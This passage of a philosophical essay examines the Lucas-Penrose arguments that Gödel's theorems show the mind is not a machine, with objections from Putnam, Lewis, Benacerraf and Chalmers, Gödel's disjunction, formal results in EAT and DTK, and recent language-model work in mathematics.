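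Lucas also points out that people can sometimes prove a system consistent by going outside it. Gerhard Gentzen did this for arithmetic, using a stronger form of induction than Peano arithmetic allows. This is good evidence that mathematicians aren't limited to Peano arithmetic. But a system that captured all of Anna's reasoning would include Gentzen's methods if she accepts them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* similarly says it isn't clear that we can step outside ourselves, even if we can step outside Peano arithmetic.

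Putnam's objection defeats the argument because Lucas has not shown that step 4 is true for the machine that supposedly matches the person.

### Lewis on the arithmetic that Lucas claims

In 1969 Lewis raised a similar difficulty about everything Lucas claims to know. He gave the name "Lucas arithmetic" to a body of truths that includes the Gödel sentences missing from Peano arithmetic. As Lucas (2003) restates the objection in *Lucas against Mechanism*, a person who could produce all of Lucas arithmetic would certainly not be a Turing machine. But Lewis saw no reason to suppose that Lucas could tell in general which sentences belong to it.

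Lucas replied that he needs only one sentence of this arithmetic that the machine in question can't produce. One sentence would be enough, but if Lucas is himself a consistent machine, it has to be his own Gödel sentence. Recognising the Gödel sentences of thousands of other machines would show only that he isn't any of them. Lewis's objection also defeats the argument, because Lucas gives no independent reason to think that he can always find the sentence he needs.

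### Reasoners that make mistakes

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Such a machine would prove its own Gödel sentence, so the argument would fail at step 3.

Lucas answers that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", like a machine's occasional malfunctions. He says we withdraw a contradiction when we notice it, and we aren't willing to assert just anything, whereas every sentence is provable in an inconsistent formal system. He also considers a machine that avoids open contradiction by rejecting the longer proof whenever it proves both a sentence and its negation. He thinks this rule is too arbitrary to count as reasoning, since the machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another only to avoid contradiction.

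Our reasoning might also contain a contradiction so deep that nobody has found it. In the 1990 paper, Lucas concedes that his argument is useless against this possibility, but he replies that a mechanist who accepts it gives up any claim to have rational arguments for mechanism. That reply goes too far, because the informal set theory that mathematicians once used turned out to be inconsistent, as Lucas himself mentions, and much of what they had done with it was still correct. Still, the possibility of a hidden contradiction only weakens Lucas's argument, because it isn't evidence that human arithmetic contains one.

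Turing's distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion leads to a stronger objection. Lucas compares human mistakes to malfunctions, which are errors of functioning. But a machine can also reach a wrong conclusion while following its program perfectly, and then correct it. Lucas discusses such a machine, proposed by the logician Hartley Rogers, which adopts unproved sentences such as Goldbach's conjecture as provisional axioms and drops any that turn out to cause a contradiction. Lucas objects that if the machine chooses axioms by definite rules, Gödel's method applies to those rules as well.

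Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to Rogers's machine in the way Lucas needs, because the theorem requires a mechanical check for whether a sentence is an axiom. The machine has mechanical rules for revising its provisional axioms, but there may be no mechanical way to tell which ones it will keep forever, since a contradiction could always turn up later.

Suppose, for example, that a machine starts with Peano arithmetic and goes through all the other sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order. It accepts each one, but switches to the negation if it finds a contradiction with what it accepted earlier. If it reverses its decision on an early sentence, it reconsiders the later ones. Its decision on any given sentence eventually stops changing, although the machine can't determine when that has happened. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentences it settles on are consistent and complete. Gödel's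 theorem doesn't rule this out, because no program can list exactly those sentences. They are only limit-computable, like the answers to the halting problem.

Lucas's better objection is that this machine might settle on the negation of a Gödel sentence, which is false. Some of its final beliefs will be false, since even a method like this can't converge on every truth of arithmetic and no others. Lucas thinks such errors disqualify it as a model of the mind. But this assumes that a mathematician with unlimited time would never settle on a falsehood, which he hasn't shown. Turing's reply therefore defeats Lucas's argument as it applies to machines that revise their beliefs, which are more like people than a machine that only adds to a list of theorems.

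The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained more generally that people don't just utter theorems. They also joke, make slips of the tongue and talk nonsense. Lucas reasonably answered that a model of a person who knows arithmetic must include that knowledge, whatever else it includes. Dennett's complaint weakens step 2 without refuting it, since it does not show that a person's considered mathematical judgements fail to form a consistent system.

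### A sentence that Lucas can't assert

*Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) is a reply to Lucas by the philosopher C. Whiteley. He does not maintain that mechanism is true, but he doubts that what looks like a "logical conjuring-trick" can settle the issue. He is responsible for this sentence:

> Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.

If Lucas asserts the sentence, he contradicts himself. If he is consistent, he never asserts it, and so it is true. Everyone else can assert it without contradicting themselves. By the reasoning in step 5, other people can do something that Lucas can't, but this hardly shows that he has a different kind of mind.

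Lucas's 1990 paper suggests how he could answer. In it he says that we can dismiss "This statement is untrue" as viciously self-referential, because we don't know what it claims until someone makes it, and no one can make it until they know what it claims. Gödel's sentence avoids this difficulty because it is a definite statement of arithmetic. Lucas could add that he can see why Whiteley's sentence is true even if he can't assert it.

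Whiteley's sentence weakens Lucas's argument but doesn't defeat it. It shows that someone may be unable to assert a truth that is obvious to everybody else, and that this inability need not be a sign of being a machine, but not that human reasoning has an arithmetical Gödel sentence.

Another inconclusive objection, from David Boyer, is that a person says and writes only a finite amount in her lifetime, so a machine could reproduce all of it after her death. Lucas answers that the question is what a living person *could* do. He compares the machine to a recording of a pianist's last concert, which can't play a request. This is a fair answer, but it means that his argument is about an idealised mind with unlimited time, and we have little evidence of what such a mind could prove.

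### Benacerraf and the unknown machine

In 1967 Benacerraf asked what would follow if Lucas's reasoning were made precise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result is that either no formal system captures everything people can prove in arithmetic, or one does but no human can comprehend its specification. Lucas needs the first possibility to be true, but Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out the second. Steiner (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, credits Benacerraf with showing that Lucas tacitly assumes that if I am a machine, I can know which one I am.

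Lucas replies that a mechanist who won't specify the machine offers a "black box", and that we have no reason to think the box contains a machine at all. He adds that if a specification is too complicated for one person to work out the machine's Gödel sentence, other mathematicians and computers could help.

The first answer sets too high a standard for the mechanist. Evidence about how brains work could support mechanism before anybody can write down the program, just as a doctor can have good evidence that an infection is bacterial before anyone has identified the bacterium. The second answer addresses the easier half of the problem. Computers can help to write out a very long Gödel sentence, but Anna must still know that the system is consistent before she can conclude that the sentence is true.

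Benacerraf's conclusion needs some care, because in one sense a machine can know which machine it is. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a theorem-proving program obtain its own source code. If the program is consistent and meets the other conditions of Gödel's theorem, it can't prove that the program with that code is consistent. So if Anna is a consistent machine, she might read her own specification in a brain scan and have good evidence that it is hers, but she couldn't prove that the system it describes is consistent.

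This defeats the argument, because Anna could be a machine and still find everything in Gödel's reasoning convincing. She could work out the Gödel sentences of many simpler machines and see that they are true. If somebody handed her the specification of the machine that matches her, she could write out its Gödel sentence too, but she could not prove it. In *Satan stultified*, a reply to Benacerraf that first appeared in 1968, Lucas (2003) accepts that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones. One of those premises would have to be that Anna can tell that the machine that matches her is consistent.

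## Penrose's second argument and Gödel's disjunction

Lucas's argument works only if Anna can tell that the machine that matches her is consistent. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the physicist Roger Penrose first tried to show that she can, then offered a second argument that doesn't depend on her being able to.

Penrose begins by arguing that mathematicians can't be using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), but points out that a mathematician such as Anna might be a sound system without being able to see that the system is sound. Penrose tries to rule this out by arguing that any system that matched her would consist of axioms she finds true and rules she finds valid, so she could check it. Chalmers answers that the system might be a simulation of her whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs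 yes or no. Some set of axioms and rules would give the same results, but the rules could be as complicated as the simulation, so Anna could reason reliably without being able to check them.

Penrose could reply that an idealised mathematician can check any system. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, objects that this assumes what Penrose wants to prove. Someone who could tell whether any given system is consistent could also solve the halting problem, which no machine can do. Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, finds it implausible that even an idealised mind could do this, and notes that Per Lindström had made similar remarks.

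### The argument from "I am F"

Penrose's second argument comes late in the same chapter, and Chalmers thinks that most commentators missed it. In it, "I am F" is short for "system F contains all the methods of mathematical proof that people could ever use". Anna reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On my supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
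4. F′ is therefore consistent, so its Gödel sentence G′ is true and F′ doesn't prove it.
5. I have just shown that if I am F, then G′ is true. F can prove whatever I can, so F proves this conditional.
6. F′ contains F and the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves G′.
7. Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other, so I am not F.

Nothing depends on which system F is, so Anna concludes that she isn't any system.

Lucas's reply to Putnam gave no reason to think that Anna could see that the updated machine's Gödel sentence is true. The extra axiom addresses this weakness. Here the updated machine is F′, and Anna seems to see that its Gödel sentence is true without examining F.

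In Chalmers's version, Anna must *know* that she is F, so the argument would show only that nobody could discover which system she is. Penrose (1996) replies that she only needs to suppose that she is F, and that the argument, if it works, rules out her being F whether or not she could find out.

### Whether a reasoner can vouch for itself

Chalmers locates the mistake in step 2, where Anna relies on her own soundness. Using a suggestion from Daryl McCullough, he shows that this kind of self-trust leads to a contradiction even if no machine could match her. Suppose that Anna knows basic arithmetic and meets four conditions:

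- If she can assert something, she can also assert that she believes it.
- She knows that she believes whatever follows from her beliefs by ordinary inference.
- She knows that if she believes something, she believes that she believes it.
- She asserts, with complete certainty, that her beliefs contain no contradiction.

Gödel's method produces a sentence D that is equivalent to "Anna doesn't believe D". If she believed D, she would believe both that she doesn't believe it and that she does, which is a contradiction. She is certain that her beliefs are consistent, so she concludes that she doesn't believe D. But this conclusion is equivalent to D, so she now believes D, and her beliefs are contradictory.

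This is Gödel's second theorem with belief in place of proof, and it doesn't require a mechanical check of Anna's beliefs. Chalmers concludes that Penrose has blamed the wrong assumption, and that we may be sound but can't be certain of it in the way the argument requires.

The problem also appears when F is the set of everything Anna can prove, whether or not a machine could list it. "I am F" is then trivially true, yet the seven steps, if valid, would refute it. So they must contain a mistake that has nothing to do with machines.

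Chalmers thinks Penrose's argument has a flaw besides its assumption that people are sound. If that were the only flaw, he writes, no sound machine could match some parts of our ability in arithmetic, which he finds implausible.

Penrose answers that mathematicians do trust their methods, because the whole point of a proof is to make people believe its conclusion. He thinks the contradiction arises because Chalmers lets the reasoner make assertions about anything whatever, much as set theory once ran into contradictions about the set of all sets. He therefore considers only P-sentences, each of which states that a particular program never halts. Gödel sentences can take this form, and so can Goldbach's conjecture. (He adds that one could use a wider class of sentences, provided that there is still some restriction.)

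He imagines a reasoner called B that asserts a P-sentence if and only if it is true. B may privately reflect that all its assertions are true without contradiction, because the sentence that would cause one, "B doesn't assert this sentence", isn't a P-sentence and B never asserts it. B isn't a machine, since it can solve the halting problem.

B shows that a reasoner can consistently trust itself within limits. But B already asserts every true P-sentence, so its reflections never lead it to a new one. A machine can also trust itself without deriving anything new from that trust. For example, a program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic could store the note "everything I list is true" in a file it never uses. Anna, however, uses her self-trust to reach G′.

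Stern also finds that restricting the principles to arithmetical sentences invalidates two steps of the argument. Suppose that "I am F" means only that F proves the same P-sentences as Anna. The conditional in step 5 mentions Anna, so it isn't a P-sentence, and "I am F" doesn't imply that F proves it. Step 3 fails because F might prove only true P-sentences and still have the false theorem "I am not F". Adding "I am F" would then make F′ inconsistent.

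This gives more importance to a criticism that Penrose regarded as technical. The logician Solomon Feferman had pointed out that *Shadows of the Mind* uses "sound" sometimes for a system that proves only truths and sometimes for one that proves only true P-sentences. Penrose accepted the correction and said that his arguments needed only the narrower sense. But F can be sound in that sense without F′ being sound.

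Without the restriction, the premises contradict each other. The argument assumes that whatever Anna can prove is true, and that she can prove whatever the argument itself establishes. John Myhill in 1960 and Richard Montague in 1963 showed that these principles are inconsistent if they apply to every sentence, including sentences about what Anna can prove. Shapiro adds, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, that the usual ways of avoiding the inconsistency either invalidate Penrose's reasoning or require presuppositions that a mechanist need not accept.

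One could try to separate the paradoxical sentences from the safe ones and apply the principles only to the safe ones. Stern points out that Penrose would need a mechanical method for doing this, because his argument supposes that a machine can follow all of Anna's reasoning. The more promising classifications that logicians have proposed are not mechanical. Penrose wrote that his real reason for rejecting mechanism was the simpler Gödelian case, not the second argument.

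### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that either no machine can produce exactly the mathematics that the human mind can prove, or there are questions of arithmetic that the human mind can never settle, or both. This conclusion, known as Gödel's disjunction, is weaker than a refutation of mechanism, which Gödel never claimed his theorems alone provide. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, likewise concludes that the theorems don't imply the first half of the disjunction by themselves.

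Suppose that some machine produces exactly the statements that an idealised human mind could prove. These statements are then the theorems of a formal system. If the system is consistent, there is a sentence of arithmetic that it neither proves nor refutes. The mind proves the same statements as the system, so it can't settle this sentence either. Gödel called such a sentence absolutely undecidable, because no proof that a person could conceive would settle it. For example, if people could prove only what the set theory ZF proves, and ZF is consistent, nobody could prove that the 215-state Turing machine runs forever.

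Gödel didn't think that the sentences in his theorem were absolutely undecidable. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, can. Third-order arithmetic can prove the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on. If people can recognise that all these systems are sound, they can prove more than any one of them, but it doesn't follow that they can prove more than every possible system.

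Gödel said that anyone who claims to see that certain axioms are all correct and contain all of mathematics contradicts himself. If he sees that they are correct, he also sees that they are consistent, which the axioms can't prove. But Gödel allowed that a machine might produce exactly K without our ever knowing, with mathematical certainty, that all its results are correct. In that case, he said, we would mistake our inability to understand ourselves for inexhaustibility.

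Gödel believed that the first half of the disjunction is true and the second false, but he didn't think he could prove either. He hoped that a proof of the first half would follow once somebody resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

### What the disjunction takes for granted

Gödel assumed that K contains only truths, but his argument needs only the weaker assumption that K is consistent, because that is all Rosser's version of the theorem requires. Without consistency, the argument fails. If the mind could prove a contradiction, it could prove every sentence. A machine that printed every sentence would then match the mind, and no question would remain unsettled, so both halves of the disjunction would be false.

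He also assumed that there is a definite set of statements that an idealised mind could prove. Boyer showed, in his objection to Lucas, that a machine could reproduce everything a real mathematician ever proves. So K must include what people could prove with unlimited time and memory, and perhaps with axioms nobody has yet thought of. Koellner says there is little agreement about how far this idealisation should go, and Stern doubts that anything both interesting and coherent can be said about what is provable in this absolute sense.

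The idealisation also makes it hard to draw conclusions about real people. Gödel thought both halves were "very decidedly opposed to materialist philosophy". The first seemed to him to imply that the mind's workings can't be reduced to those of the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. But no actual brain or mind produces all of K. So even if no machine could produce K, everything mathematicians have ever done might still be the work of their brains.

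Gödel thought the second half of his disjunction would show that mathematics isn't our own creation, because a creator must know all the properties of what he creates. But programmers seem to create things without knowing all their properties. For example, someone can write a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture without knowing whether it will halt. Gödel could reply that the programmer created only the text, and that whether the program halts depends on facts about numbers, which she did not create. But he would be assuming that mathematics isn't our creation, which is what he wanted to show.

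### Knowing that one is a machine

The logician William Reinhardt formalized the argument in the 1980s. He and others studied formal theories that add an expression for "the mind can prove that" to Peano arithmetic. One of these, EAT, also has an expression for "is true". In EAT, the mind can prove every truth of elementary logic and whatever follows from what it can prove. It never proves a falsehood. If it can prove something, it can also prove that it can. It can prove all these principles about itself.

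No person is like this, since most truths of logic are longer than anyone could read. Koellner grants these powers deliberately, because the more a mind can do, the easier it should be to show that no machine matches it. If nobody can show this for such a powerful mind, weakening the mind won't help.

Reinhardt proved that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. He also distinguished three forms of mechanism. In the table, to "be" a machine means being able to prove exactly the arithmetical statements that the machine produces.

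| Claim | Can it be added to EAT without contradiction? |
|---|---|
| The mind is some machine. | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that it is some machine. | Yes (Timothy Carlson, 2000) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows it is. | No (Reinhardt) |

To see why the last claim fails, suppose that the mind knows it is machine 17. It knows that it never proves a falsehood, so it can prove that machine 17 never does, and hence that machine 17 is consistent. Since the mind is machine 17, machine 17 also proves this. By Gödel's second theorem, machine 17 is then inconsistent, which contradicts the fact that the mind never proves a falsehood.

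The other two claims survive because the mind doesn't know which machine to reason about. Similarly, you can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had refuted mechanism overlooked this distinction. Carlson's theorem shows that nobody can refute mechanism from the principles of EAT, though it doesn't show that people are machines. Koellner thinks these principles cover everything Lucas and Penrose assumed in their earlier arguments.

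The same results make Benacerraf's conclusion precise. They concern only mathematical certainty, so a brain scan could still give Anna good evidence that she is machine 17, and she could be fairly confident that the machine is consistent.

In EAT, the mind can prove that it never proves a falsehood, whereas Chalmers derived a contradiction from a similar assumption. His derivation needs a sentence equivalent to "the mind can't prove this sentence", and Gödel's numbering can't be used to construct one in EAT. This is because "the mind can prove that" works like "not" in EAT: you can only put it in front of a sentence to make a new one. So a reasoner can consistently trust itself if its language limits what it can say about itself. Chalmers gives up complete self-trust, while EAT restricts self-reference, and neither choice supports Penrose's conclusion.

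Penrose's second argument needs the kind of self-reference that EAT excludes. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, uses a stronger theory called DTK that permits it. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, explain that DTK avoids paradox by treating some sentences as indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false. The step from proving a sentence in DTK to concluding that the mind can know it is allowed only for determinate sentences. Every sentence of arithmetic is determinate, but the conditional in Penrose's step 5 need not be, so the argument is invalid in DTK.

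Koellner proves that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of DTK, but that neither half of it can be proved or refuted in DTK. Strengthening the principles about what the mind can prove doesn't settle either half, and he gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would either. DTK is one way to resolve the paradoxes, so this is evidence against Gödel's hope that resolving them would lead to a proof that the mind isn't a machine.

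Corradini and Galvan still think that DTK reveals a difference between minds and machines. DTK proves that no system matches the mind on every sentence of its language, but this result is itself indeterminate, so the proof doesn't establish that it is true. They therefore use the weaker theorem that if a system matches the mind in arithmetic, the mind can know some determinate statement outside pure arithmetic that the system can't prove. This leaves open whether a machine could match the mind in arithmetic, the question that Lucas and Penrose claimed to have answered.

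They also claim that if a machine proves a statement of arithmetic that the mind can't, the mind can't know that the machine is consistent. Their proof wrongly assumes that a consistent system proves only truths. Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is a counterexample. The extra axiom is false and the mind in DTK can never prove it, yet that mind can prove that the system is consistent.

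### The evidence from machine mathematics

These arguments are about every possible machine, but people also use them to support claims about real computers. They may say that a computer can only apply fixed rules to fixed axioms, that it can't contribute new ideas to mathematics, or that it can't follow reasoning like Gödel's.

Recent work with language models counts against such claims. In busy beaver research, Claude Opus 4.6 proved nearly all the lemmas about four-state machines, and models helped to formalise results that use Gödel's second theorem to show that ZF can't prove certain machines run forever. But people had supplied the lemmas for the four-state proof, so it isn't evidence that a model could plan a whole proof.

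Models are also helping historians of logic. According to an editorial in The Indian Express, a team at the University of Helsinki had Claude analyse 16 of Gödel's unpublished workbooks, which people had struggled with for years. In a couple of days, the analysis revealed that Gödel had proved a vast number of theorems that nobody knew about. This is evidence that a model can interpret difficult mathematical writing, but not that it can discover theorems, since Gödel had already proved these. The editorial gives no details of how the team checked Claude's readings, so this evidence is weaker than a formal proof that anyone can check.

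The editorial suggests that Gödel's theorems may limit what AI can do, because language models are based on probability and statistics, which it describes as formal systems. But a model that uses statistics to choose its words isn't limited to outputting theorems of statistics. It can output falsehoods, and it can adopt a new axiom after processing an argument for it. If developers accept only results that the model proves in a proof assistant with fixed axioms, Gödel's theorem does imply that the model will miss some truths, but so will a mathematician who works only in that proof assistant.

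Lucas and Penrose claim that for every machine, there is some truth that people can prove and the machine can't. No number of successful proofs by a machine can refute this, because even a machine that has proved a million theorems, including some that people couldn't, might fail to prove another that people can. A machine's failures can't confirm the claim either, because the same machine might succeed with more time, and a different machine might succeed immediately.

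The theorems people have proved can't settle the question either, because for any finite list of theorems, some machine can prove them all. If someone proves a theorem that no existing computer can prove, a programmer can write a new program that includes it as an axiom.

Better evidence might come from physics. If a well-tested theory implied that brains use a process no program can simulate, that would count against mechanism. Penrose thinks such a process exists and suggests that it involves quantum gravity in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. But Chalmers points out that someone who rejects the Gödelian arguments has little reason to accept that physics is uncomputable.
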